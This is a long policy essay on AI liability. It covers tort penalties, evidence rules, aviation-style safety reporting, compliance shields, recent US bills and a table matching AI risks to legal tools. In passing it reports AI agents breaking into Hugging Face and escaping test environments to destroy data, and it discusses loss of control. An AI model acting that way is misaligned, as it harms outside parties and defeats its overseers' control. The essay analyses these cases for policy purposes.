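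Ramakrishnan's 2026 article suggests several penalties that legislatures could add to tort law. A developer that lost a case would pay extra damages if it had failed to discover and disclose the harm, or had not hired independent experts to look for such harms. After some catastrophes, directors and officers would be personally liable if the company had not hired such experts. They could also be liable if the company had skipped a precaution that a comparable developer used, and that precaution would plausibly have prevented the catastrophe.

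The developer owes the extra damages only if it loses in court, and without the study in the example, the victims have only a 20% chance of winning. The extra damages would therefore have to exceed $67.5 million, more than the harm itself, to make the study worthwhile for the developer. They would work worst where the lack of research makes a case hard to win. Ramakrishnan doubts that any such change would be enough, and concludes that the law must both require developers to investigate and give independent parties the power to check that they do.

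Under Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine, plaintiffs wouldn't have to show what the developer did wrong. They would have less reason to search its files, so lawsuits could reveal slightly less. Ramakrishnan accepts this, partly because it seems unfair to make an injured person pay for an investigation that mainly benefits the public. Many plaintiffs would still have a reason to search, because they might win punitive damages.

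### Repairs made after an accident

American evidence law already deals with a similar problem. If a company improves a product after an accident, a jury may take the improvement as an admission that the old version was unsafe, and fear of this could discourage repairs. Under Rule 407 in Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Evidence*, plaintiffs in federal court can't use later safety measures to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning, but they can use them for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the company denies it.

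Rule 407 protects repairs better than research. It covers measures that would have made the earlier injury less likely, and a study that only identifies a danger doesn't clearly qualify. It applies only to measures taken after the injury, according to the drafting committee's notes on Justia. For example, OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT in September 2025. In federal court, the rule would generally stop the family of someone who died that August from using the controls to prove negligence, but it wouldn't stop the family of someone who died the following April.

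California's version of the rule is narrower. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the Supreme Court of California held that the rule doesn't apply to strict product liability. The legal treatise chapter *§ 13.07 Strict Liability Cases* explains that the court thought a large company would make the repair anyway, to protect its image and avoid further lawsuits. The federal rule has covered strict liability since 1997, and few states still follow California.

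But the coordinated cases against OpenAI are in a California court. If the judge treats ChatGPT as a product, the families could show the jury OpenAI's later safeguards as evidence that the earlier design was defective. Strict liability would then make it riskier for OpenAI to fix its product, although the *Ault* court's reasoning may well hold for a company that gets so much public attention.

### How pilots report their mistakes

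Aviation goes further by protecting reports. In October 1974, a United Airlines incident gave warning of the crash of a TWA airliner that December, but United shared the information only within the company. The Aviation Safety Reporting System followed in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others send their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them.

In return, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) waives fines and licence suspensions for violations of its rules, on conditions that NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out:

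- the violation was inadvertent
- it involved no crime or accident, and did not show that the person was unfit for the job
- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years
- the person reported it within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have known about it.

NASA removes identifying details and destroys the original reports. The FAA may not ask who sent them.

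The system received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023. By the end of that year the total was 2,068,784. NASA's staff use the reports to warn organisations that can fix a hazard. After one warning in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted marking so that pilots wouldn't mistake a closed area for part of a taxiway.

The number of reports shows that people will report their own mistakes if the terms are right, but not how many crashes reporting has prevented. SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* also warns against drawing statistical conclusions from the number of reports alone, because reporting is voluntary.

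The FAA's promise covers only its own penalties, but AI developers also fear private lawsuits, so an AI version would need different protections. A statute could bar plaintiffs from using a safety report as evidence but still let them demand the underlying records and question the engineers. Without that access, a developer could hide damaging facts by putting them in a report.

Anonymity would also be harder to preserve. Removing a pilot's name from a report hides who filed it because there are so many pilots, but anyone in the industry could guess which company had lost control of 700 agents. Developers' employees could still report anonymously if the receiving body kept the details vague, but that would make the reports less useful to other developers.

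The exclusion of accidents is worth copying. A developer whose agents tried and failed to break into a website could report the attempt with protection, and since nobody was hurt, no victim would lose a claim. A report about the attack on Hugging Face would get no protection, because that break-in succeeded.

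## Should obeying safety rules protect a company from being sued?

Some legislators have proposed going further than keeping safety reports out of court. Under their proposals, a developer that obeyed the safety rules or passed an audit would defeat a lawsuit over harm its model later caused. American law doesn't usually give companies that much protection.

### What obeying a rule proves

By default, breaking a safety rule hurts a defendant much more than obeying one helps. Suppose a state requires chatbot companies to have a procedure for users who mention suicide, and a user dies. Many courts will treat the lack of a procedure as carelessness in itself, but even if the company had one, the jury may still decide that a careful company would have done more.

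The difference exists because legislatures usually write safety rules as minimums. A driver who stays under the speed limit in thick fog can still be negligent. Courts treat industry custom much the same way. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but a federal appeals court held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

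The EU's revised Product Liability Directive has a similar imbalance. Courts must presume that a product was defective if it broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm. A company that obeyed the requirements has a complete defence only if obeying them caused the defect.

Compliance with California's SB 53 would be especially weak evidence of care, because developers write the safety frameworks they have to follow. If compliance were a complete defence, a developer could decide for itself what it had to do to avoid liability.

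### Three departures from the default

Some states have created a compliance defence, which gives obeying safety rules more weight in court. In Texas, courts presume that a drug's warnings were adequate if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved them. A patient can overcome that presumption only in a few situations, such as when the company withheld information from the agency. Michigan went further in 1995 and barred most suits over FDA-approved drugs, but it repealed that law in 2023.

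A legislature can also offer immunity to companies that voluntarily obtain safety certification. This is the "carrot" in Haykel's comparison of liability policies. Ohio has had a similar law since 2018, which gives companies that follow a recognised cybersecurity standard a defence to tort suits over data breaches.

If Congress fully preempts state tort law, states can no longer decide whether obeying safety rules protects a company from being sued. Unless Congress also creates a federal right to sue, the victim has no claim, even against a careless company.

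### A burst catheter and an amputated arm

American law treats medical devices and drugs differently, even though the FDA reviews both.

In 1996 a doctor opening Charles Riegel's blocked artery inflated a Medtronic balloon catheter beyond the pressure stated on its label. The catheter burst, and Riegel needed emergency bypass surgery. He and his wife sued over its design and labelling. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them 8–1. A 1976 statute bars states from imposing requirements on medical devices that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The Court held that a tort judgment would impose such a requirement, because it would penalise Medtronic for selling the catheter the FDA had approved.

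The FDA had reviewed the catheter through its most demanding procedure, which took an average of 1,200 hours per device. Most devices go through a quicker one that mainly checks whether they are equivalent to something already on sale. In 2005 the agency approved 32 devices by the demanding route and cleared 3,148 by the quick one. The quick route generally doesn't block lawsuits, so a manufacturer is protected only after a thorough review. Even then, patients can sue if the company broke the federal rules.

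In 2000, a clinic injected Diana Levine, a Vermont musician, with Phenergan, an anti-nausea drug made by Wyeth. The drug entered an artery, gangrene set in, and surgeons amputated her forearm. The FDA-approved label warned of this danger but did not forbid the method of injection. A jury awarded Levine $7.4 million, and in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) the Supreme Court upheld the judgment by six votes to three.

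Congress had not passed a preemption clause for prescription drugs, and FDA rules let Wyeth strengthen its warning without waiting for permission. The Court noted that the FDA had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs, while manufacturers knew more about their own products, especially as new risks emerged after approval. Levine had shown that at least 20 earlier patients had needed amputations after Phenergan injections.

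Two years later, in *PLIVA v. Mensing*, the Court blocked similar suits against makers of generic drugs, because federal law requires them to copy the brand-name label. A patient's right to sue over an inadequate warning can therefore depend on whether the pharmacist supplied the brand-name or generic version. The result is harsh, but it rests on the principle that a court shouldn't make a company pay for failing to do something the law prohibited.

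AI developers' position is much closer to Wyeth's than to Medtronic's. They can add a safeguard or withdraw a model at any time, and they keep learning about its dangers after release. No federal agency has to approve a frontier model before its release. The argument for shielding compliant developers from lawsuits would be stronger if an agency examined each model thoroughly and forbade developers to change it without permission, though such a rule could delay urgent repairs.

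### Section 230

Section 230 shows how a liability shield with no safety requirement can protect companies that take no precautions. In 1995 a New York court decided that Prodigy, an online service, could be liable for a user's defamatory post, partly because Prodigy screened messages. A service that screened nothing would have been safer in court. Congress removed this penalty for moderation the next year by passing Section 230, but the law also protects services that don't moderate.

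*Zeran v. America Online* (1997) shows how broad Section 230 immunity is. An anonymous user posted advertisements for T-shirts with offensive jokes about the Oklahoma City bombing and listed Kenneth Zeran's phone number. Zeran received death threats and repeatedly asked America Online to act, but the advertisements kept reappearing. A federal appeals court ruled that he couldn't sue the company, even though the company knew about the advertisements.

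The shield fits chatbots poorly. Tran (2026) explains in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* that it covers material from "another information content provider", and that anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the material counts as a provider. A developer arguably helps create whatever its chatbot writes.

According to Tran, no case about AI-generated text had seriously tested the question as of April 2026. OpenAI won *Walters v. OpenAI*, over ChatGPT's false claim linking a radio host to embezzlement, under ordinary defamation law. Tran suggests that AI companies have avoided relying on Section 230 because a loss could destroy a defence that is useful while it remains uncertain.

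Section 230 also shows that legal protection for a young industry can last a long time. In three decades, Congress has significantly narrowed it only once, with a 2018 exception for sex trafficking.

### Why a shield might help

Shielding developers that follow safety rules from lawsuits makes their obligations more predictable. As the economic models showed, a developer that can't tell what a court will consider reasonable may take too much care or too little. If a published standard defined reasonable care, the developer could plan its precautions to meet it.

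Another argument for a shield is that, without one, a developer that has paid to satisfy the regulator may also have to pay damages because a jury weighed the same risks differently. The majority in *Riegel* worried that juries see the patient a device injured but not the patients it helped. A jury hearing a case about a computer worm built with an AI model would see the ruined computers, but perhaps not the security teams that had used the model to fix flaws.

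The third argument applies mainly where oversight is voluntary. Suppose a developer's chatbot is expected to cause $30 million of harm. Certification would cost $5 million and reduce the harm to $10 million, but victims have only a 20% chance of winning in court either way. Without immunity, certification cuts the developer's expected damages from $6 million to $2 million, which saves less than certification costs. If certification brings complete immunity, it saves the developer the whole $6 million, so the developer gets certified. Society avoids $20 million of harm for $5 million, although victims bear the remaining $10 million themselves.

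A fine for refusing certification would be a simpler way to get the same result, and victims would keep the right to sue. Without a shield, certification leaves the developer only $1 million worse off, so a fine slightly larger than that would be enough if it were certain to be imposed. A shield therefore makes most sense when the government can't require certification or can't enforce the requirement.

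### How a shield removes the gain from doing more

Now suppose the developer is certified and its chatbot still has a 2% chance of doing $500 million of harm, or $10 million of expected harm. A safeguard that the standard doesn't mention would cost $3 million and halve that chance. It would prevent $5 million of expected harm, so the developer ought to add it.

Assume that a jury might find the developer careless for omitting the safeguard but wouldn't if the developer had added it. The developer's choice then depends on how much legal weight the certificate carries:

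| Effect of meeting the standard | Victims' chance of winning if the safeguard is missing | Expected damages the safeguard saves | Does the developer add it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of care | 70% | $7 million | Yes |
| Weak presumption of care | 40% | $4 million | Yes |
| Strong presumption of care | 20% | $2 million | No |
| Complete shield | 0% | $0 | No |
| Complete shield, but the standard now requires the safeguard | 90% | $9 million | Yes |

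The percentages are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. The more protection the certificate gives, the less the developer gains by exceeding the standard. If the protection were complete, the developer would add the safeguard only for other reasons, such as concern for its reputation.

The last row shows that a shield can work if regulators update the standard quickly, which will be hard for AI while people are still discovering the dangers. With a shield, a gap in the rules like the one in California's definition of a reportable incident would excuse developers from dealing with the omitted danger until officials closed the gap.

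Protecting companies from lawsuits could also discourage them from investigating safety problems. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), a staff analysis of a proposed certification law, gives the hypothetical example of a fleet operator that notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but deploys it anyway, killing a pedestrian. The family couldn't sue unless the misconduct was intentional, so a business would be legally safer if it didn't examine the software it bought. The staff also expected competing certifiers to lower their standards to attract clients.

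Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, made perhaps the best argument against the proposal. If a standard is good, a company that meets it can already use that fact to persuade a jury, so a shield changes the outcome mainly when the standard was inadequate. Supporters of a shield can reply that juries make mistakes and even a successful defence is expensive. A presumption that the company took reasonable care, which victims could overcome with good evidence, would partly address that concern without protecting a company that ignored an obvious danger.

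### How California dropped its shield

The staff were analysing SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney proposed in March 2025. Under his proposal, private organisations chosen by the state attorney general would certify AI models and applications. Certification would be a defence to any claim for personal injury or property damage except one for intentional misconduct. The defence would cover both the developer of a certified system and businesses that used it. A family whose child died after a certified chatbot encouraged suicide would have had no claim, even under California's chatbot law. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifiers.

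Business groups opposed the bill too. The California Chamber of Commerce objected to vague terms such as "heightened care", and TechNet, a technology industry group, wanted the state to use established standards bodies.

In April 2025 McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a presumption that a certified developer had taken due care, which victims could rebut with evidence. The version enacted in September 2026 dropped the presumption too. Under the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an audit done to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over AI harm. That is essentially the default rule, so victims can still bring ordinary tort suits.

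The law doesn't require developers to undergo an audit, and failing to meet one of its standards doesn't make them liable by itself. Because the law doesn't protect audited developers from liability, their main legal reason to volunteer is that a good audit might persuade a jury in their favor. The state has until January 2028 to publish its criteria for choosing auditors.

### The White House and misuse by third parties

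In its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, the White House (2026) asked Congress in March to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". States could still enforce general laws, including those against fraud and those protecting consumers and children. But they could not regulate AI development or "penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". Congress has not enacted these recommendations.

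Most suits over suicides linked to chatbots would probably survive, because they rely on general tort law and don't involve a third party's crime, but suits over misuse might not. The framework doesn't define "penalize", and much depends on whether it covers only fines or also damages paid to victims.

Both estates in the Soelberg murder-suicide are suing OpenAI. If the clause covers damages, it might block the claim by the mother's estate, because that suit is over a killing her son committed. The son's estate could probably continue its suit. This difference would be hard to justify, since the mother was the innocent victim.

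Congress gave gun manufacturers similar protection in 2005, but with exceptions, including one for companies that knowingly break laws on selling or marketing guns. The framework lists no exceptions, even for a developer that skipped every reasonable safeguard.

The clause could also affect the rules states write. Tran thinks a narrow requirement, such as California's suicide-prevention procedure for companion chatbots, would probably survive. A broad duty to monitor users and adapt safeguards would be more vulnerable, because a developer could argue that the state was really punishing it for what users did.

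Some Republicans were considering a very different approach in the Trump America AI Act, a Senate discussion draft from the same month. It would give developers a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm and let states offer stronger protection, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). People could still sue in tort, and doing so might become easier.

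### The House draft's three-year freeze

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Federal rules on transparency, incident reports and audits would replace those of California, New York and Illinois, and the federal rules would carry penalties of up to $1 million a day.

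The freeze would not apply to ordinary tort suits. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, says the draft preserves common-law remedies, including product-liability claims, as well as state laws on the use of AI. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, still called the preemption a "generational mistake", because states could no longer respond to new dangers with laws on AI development.

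The draft would give immunity only to the federally licensed auditors that large developers would have to hire. Nobody could sue these auditors over losses caused by a model they had audited, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. Without this protection, a small auditor might refuse to examine a model that could do billions of dollars of damage. But a careless auditor would then have little to fear except losing its licence, and victims of a bankrupt developer would have one fewer company to sue.

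Courts can block a lawsuit even when a statute has a clause preserving such suits. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver injured in a 1987 car sued because it had no airbag. Under the federal car-safety statute, obeying a safety standard did not exempt anyone from common-law liability, but the Supreme Court blocked the suit because regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several safety systems. If federal officials gave AI developers a similar choice of safeguards, a developer could argue that a suit over its choice conflicted with federal policy.

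Suppose a careless developer causes harm in each of three ways. The victims' chances of being able to sue it would differ under the main proposals:

| Harm | SB 813 as first proposed | SB 813 as enacted | White House framework | June House draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot encourages a suicide | No, if the chatbot was certified | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| A customer uses a model to build a worm that destroys computers | No, if the model was certified | Yes | Doubtful | Yes |
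| Agents escape during testing and destroy another company's data | Yes, if the developer had not yet had the model certified | Yes | Probably | Yes |

A "yes" means only that the proposal would not block the suit. The victim would still face the usual obstacles, such as proving causation.

In July, Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as drawn from the June draft. By mid-September, committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The text of the Senate bill that Stan described had not been published, so nobody could tell whether its override of state AI laws would still allow tort suits.

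### Bessent's refusal

On 15 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that the government shouldn't give AI labs "a liability exemption, which is what they are asking for". He called liability the best way to guarantee safety (Bracken 2026, *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). With this policy, people could still sue the labs under ordinary tort law.

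The labs may not all have been asking for such an exemption. Dario Amodei had just proposed a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations while companies worked on voluntary standards. That is much less than immunity from suits by injured people. But OpenAI had earlier backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harm caused by AI.

Bessent repeated the refusal on CNBC a week later and said that OpenAI's management was responsible for the attack on Hugging Face (Pringle, 2026, *Government will not be 'liability shield' for AI labs amid safety standoff*). These statements don't bind Congress or the courts, and they are hard to reconcile with the March framework. A rule that protects developers from claims over criminal misuse is a liability exemption, even if it covers only some of the harm their models cause. Trahan's CLAIM Act, which Wu reported in October, would move the law in the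 other direction.

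## Which tool should lead for which kind of AI risk?

Bessent's refusal to exempt the labs was part of his broader position that existing liability law would do more for AI safety than new rules. Eastland reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar and still an adviser to Trump, argues the same. Several scholars rank the tools differently.

### The administration's case for liability

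In a September interview, Sacks said companies have a basic duty to make their products safe and shouldn't ask for antitrust or liability exemptions in return. He agreed with Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, that developers of unsafe models could face civil and even criminal cases, according to a Chinese summary of the interview (凤凰网, *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头*, 2026). *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks wants product liability to discipline developers and opposes an approval regime.

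Bessent reasons that responsibility should lie with the people who can act. Pringle quotes him as saying that the labs "can slow down any time they want to".

This is a good argument against a liability shield, but it doesn't show that rules are unnecessary. Bessent's own example was a lab employee warning of a 10% chance of an extinction-level event. Nobody could collect damages after such an event, so refusing a shield does little to deter a lab from risking it.

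Product liability would also not cover some of the incidents that worry the administration, such as OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, which didn't involve a sale. Eastland quotes Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, who says it "remains unsettled" whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm.

### The accord of 29 September

The administration paired its preference for liability with a voluntary agreement. On 29 September Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

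- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the text leaves room for future laws and that the companies were already taking some of the steps in the accord or had promised to.

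Still, the accord could matter in a negligence case, because a signatory that skipped the outside audit would have to explain why it ignored a precaution its own leaders had endorsed.

It may also matter to prosecutors. In November the Justice Department set up a task force to coordinate its criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026). On 3 December the department announced guidance on how prosecutors will judge compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use AI (Department of Justice, 2026). *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the guidance cites the accord's call for rigorous internal controls, but that the department says it won't act as a "general regulator" of AI. A good compliance programme matters most once prosecutors suspect a crime, so the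 guidance adds little when it is doubtful that anyone committed one, as with Hugging Face.

### Marcus's objection

Before the companies signed, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the AI industry, argued in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy* (Marcus, 2026) that liability is not a reason to avoid regulation. He agrees with Sacks that AI companies should pay for the damage they cause. But commercial aviation has both liability and regulation, and Marcus argues that it needs both.

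The essay describes a 2023 Senate hearing at which Senator Hawley suggested that Congress simply let people sue AI companies, because industries usually capture the agencies that are supposed to watch them. Marcus replied that litigation can take a decade or more and that existing law has gaps. Hawley answered that the threat of litigation is itself powerful. Marcus now counts Hawley as a supporter of both lawsuits and regulation.

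Marcus is right that the tools are compatible, and Shavell's model shows why using both can work better than using either alone. But Marcus goes too far in calling liability "pointless" without the right regulation, since Garcia won a ruling and a settlement without any AI statute. The aviation example also doesn't show how to divide the work between courts and regulators for a particular AI risk.

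### Liability at the centre, or regulation first?

Weil puts liability at the centre because Weil thinks the main problem is that developers don't bear the risks they create for others. Some safety rules would clearly be worth their cost, but Weil expects developers that face full liability to do most of what those rules require anyway. This holds only if developers judge the risk correctly and expect to pay for it. Weil also wants legislatures to set the liability rules in advance instead of waiting for courts to do it.

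Van der Merwe and colleagues give tort law an "important, albeit subsidiary, role". They would probably choose regulation if they had to pick one, because developers may misjudge their own risks and some harms are too large or too diffuse for damages. They also note that judges sometimes limit liability for large-scale harm because they consider "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability unfair, so even a developer that could afford to pay for a disaster might not have to. Most claims also settle before judgment, which gives courts few chances to develop the law.

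Ramakrishnan, one of the three, later took a stronger position in the 2026 article, which calls liability alone "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse" because it can discourage developers from investigating dangers.

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, would give contracts a larger role and tort law a narrow one. In *Where We Are Headed Part II*, Ball expects AI to become a foundational technology, more like energy than social media. A business buying AI could agree with the developer in advance on who pays for which failures, so juries would settle fewer technical disputes. Ball also doubts that tort suits make companies much safer, which is reasonable given the mixed evidence from other industries.

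Contracts work well when both sides can bargain. An airline can insist that a developer reimburse it for an agent's mistakes, but a 14-year-old clicking through terms of service can't negotiate, and the owner of a hacked server has no contract with the developer. A contract can still help an outsider indirectly, because an airline that has to compensate the outsider can recover the money from the developer. But the airline has to pay the outsider only if tort law, or something like it, requires it to. Ball accepts that contracts don't deal with catastrophes, and expects some, hopefully modest, regulation of the companies that build foundation models.

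Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, objects to state liability rules for different reasons. He fears that they would vary from state to state and burden small developers, and that judges lack the expertise to apply them consistently. LawAI argues in a reply that Frazier understates the limits of federal regulation.

### Six risks

Some people favor different tools for different risks instead of a single ranking. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, told Canadian parliamentarians that liability under existing law should deal with current harms but that superintelligence needs a different solution, according to openparliament.ca.

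The table below applies the same approach to six risks. It uses three of Shavell's considerations (ability to pay, traceability and knowledge) and adds whether anyone could undo the harm.

| Risk | Could the developer pay? | Could victims trace the harm? | Who knows most? | Could anyone undo the harm? | Lead tool | Supporting tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot harms its user | Usually | Usually, though causation is hard to prove | The developer | Money losses, yes; a death, no | Tort law | Specific safety rules |
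| An agent damages an outsider's systems | Usually | Only if someone keeps and shares records | The developer | Mostly | Tort law | Monitoring and disclosure rules |
| A model helps build a mass-casualty weapon | No | Often not | The developer about the model, governments about weapons | No | Regulation | Compulsory insurance |
| People lose control of a very capable system | No | Perhaps, if courts still work | Nobody knows enough | Perhaps not | Regulation, including power to stop training | Penalties for near misses |
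| Election interference and other diffuse harm | Courts would rarely award damages | Rarely | Developers and online platforms, each in part | Rarely | Regulation | Criminal law |
| A state steals a model's weights | Not for everything the thief might do | Rarely | Spy agencies about the attackers, the developer about its own security | No | Security rules, with government help | Negligence suits |

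**Chatbots that harm users.** Tort law should lead here, mainly because a general-purpose chatbot can hurt people in many ways. It might reinforce a delusion or draw up a dangerous medication schedule. No legislature could list every failure beforehand, but a jury can consider the one that occurred. The developer usually knows far more than an agency about how its chatbot behaves, and the transcript records what the chatbot wrote.

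Death is irreversible, so it would be wrong to rely on lawsuits alone. Where a danger is already known, a rule can require precautions before anyone dies, such as age checks and procedures for suicidal users. Such rules also make it easier for families to win in court. Contracts could cover small losses, for instance by promising a refund when an AI assistant buys something without permission.

**Agents that damage outsiders' systems.** These cases resemble ordinary accidents, and most losses so far have been small enough for a developer to pay. But the agent break-ins showed that tort law can lead only if legislatures or courts let victims recover purely financial losses.

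Victims also have to find out what happened. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office as well as to the public. American state laws may be ill-equipped for such events. A duty to monitor agents, keep their records and notify victims would make lawsuits much more useful.

**Mass-casualty weapons.** Suppose a model has a 1% chance of enabling an attack that does $500 billion of harm, so the expected harm is $5 billion. The developer can pay at most $50 billion, which is all it is worth, and victims have a 20% chance of tracing the attack to the model and winning in court. The developer then expects to pay $100 million, or 2% of the expected harm. Strict liability might raise the victims' chance of winning, but even if they were certain to win, the developer could pay for only a tenth of the harm.

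The case for regulation is also stronger than usual because of what governments know. A developer understands its model, but governments hold secret information about weapons and may know which answers would help an attacker most. Officials can also act at points beyond the model, for example by requiring makers of custom DNA to screen their customers.

Compulsory insurance is the better supporting tool because the developer pays the premium even if nobody can trace an attack. It would cover only a small part of the loss, so it can't replace testing before release.

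**Loss of control.** Weil's best objection to regulation applies here, since no regulator can write rules that would make an extremely capable system safe. But officials can forbid escapes from test environments, require a wait between models, or pause a training run to investigate a warning sign. None of these measures depends on the developer being able to pay damages.

Such rules give a developer little reason to invent safeguards that officials haven't thought of. Penalties for near misses could give it that reason. Civil penalties would work better than damages because a state could collect them after an AI's failed escape that injured nobody. Officials would still have trouble setting the amount.

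**Election interference and other diffuse harm.** Weil agrees with van der Merwe and colleagues that tort law handles these harms badly. Regulation leads mostly because the alternatives are worse. In the United States, the First Amendment restricts rules about political content, so a rule about conduct would be legally safer. It might require developers to look for and report networks of fake accounts that use their models. Criminal law can reach the people who run an interference operation, unless they are abroad.

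**Theft of weights by a state.** Weil concedes that developers may be unable to protect their models from a determined government, no matter how much they would owe in damages. He therefore accepts that some security rules, combined with direct government help, may be justified. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest a duty to secure the weights of high-risk models.

Negligence suits are more useful when a weaker thief, such as a dishonest employee, steals a model. Even then, the people the model harms may not know where it came from.

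### What the labels hide

The positions are closer than they sound. The clearest example is Weil's version of compulsory insurance, which Weil calls "a bit of a hybrid". A developer couldn't deploy its system unless it found an affordable insurer or raised enough capital from investors. That is very close to a licence, except that private companies decide whether to grant it.

Weil also thinks that openly releasing model weights may need direct regulation. Suppose Meta publishes a model, a Chinese lab learns from it and catches up, and OpenAI responds by rushing out a system that hurts someone. Weil considers it implausible that a court would hold Meta liable, even though its decision to publish contributed to the accident.

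Van der Merwe and colleagues want tort law to fill the gap until regulation arrives and to remain in force afterwards. They also raise the possibility of requiring some developers to carry insurance. So both sides want to keep lawsuits and have some rules about security, and both would consider compulsory insurance.

Even Sacks accepts some regulation. He called standards for transparency and audits a "good idea", provided the auditors are truly independent of the AI companies. If Congress made the accord's outside audit compulsory, it would roughly follow his description. It would also go further than California's audit law, which lets developers refuse.

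The main disagreement is over who should have the power to stop a dangerous model before it hurts anyone. Sacks would leave that power with the developer. Weil would give insurers and investors an effective veto, and van der Merwe and colleagues list licensing by officials as one option. The choice makes little difference in most chatbot cases, but it could be decisive for weapons and loss of control.

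### If warnings are rare

The table assumes that some dangerous systems fail in small ways before they cause serious harm. If they don't, penalties for near misses would almost never apply, and compulsory insurance should replace them as the supporting tool for loss-of-control risk, even though insurers would mostly be guessing at what to charge.

Regulators would also struggle, because incident reports would contain nothing alarming and legislators would find it harder to justify a costly rule. The case for powers to require a wait or stop training would be stronger, because people would have no second chance, but the evidence for using those powers at any particular moment would be weaker.

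The two tort-led assignments would stay the same. Chatbots and agents already cause enough small harms to keep courts busy.

### If agencies are weak

This is already the case in the United States. A draft of the June executive order proposed that the government review powerful models for 90 days before release, but Trump eventually approved 30 days. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* cites an adviser who said Trump delayed the stricter version after the industry and Sacks objected.

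A weak agency is still worth having for the worst risks. In the weapon example, an agency that stopped one in ten such models would prevent an average of $500 million of harm per model, while the developer's expected damages would justify spending at most $100 million on precautions. But an agency's approval should not protect the developer from lawsuits, since a weak agency will approve some dangerous models.

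If no agency were capable of regulating AI, compulsory insurance and strict liability would have to be the main tools for weapons and loss of control. An insurance requirement needs fewer expert officials, because insurers do most of the risk assessment. At present it would be a poor substitute for a capable agency, because insurers are unlikely to sell nearly enough cover.

The weakness of agencies matters less for everyday harms because state attorneys general can do much of the supporting work, as they are already trying to do in their suits against OpenAI.

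### If development moves abroad

Victims of a foreign chatbot or agent may win in an American court but be unable to collect damages. Tort law could still lead, but the defendant worth suing would often be the business that deployed the system. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive already lets victims claim against an importer when the manufacturer is outside the EU. Importers and deployers know less about the model than its developer does, so they would probably respond by choosing suppliers carefully and demanding contracts that reimburse them. Contracts, Ball's preferred tool, would then play a larger role.

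The change is much greater for weapons and loss of control, where an international agreement would have to take the lead, with national regulation enforcing it. A government can keep a foreign company's hosted model out of its market, but it can't inspect a laboratory in another country or easily stop people from downloading weights. Some researchers have drafted an agreement that would halt the development of superintelligence until people can build it safely, and they accept that it would be costly.

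Governments are far from this. In September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to Rugaber and colleagues. Days later, Trump said he hadn't wanted to do anything with China, because the United States was ahead.

Governments could also take over the most powerful AI systems. Weil points out that liability and most regulation start to break down if a state nationalises AI. People generally can't sue a government without its consent, and an agency would have to enforce its rules against the government it belongs to.
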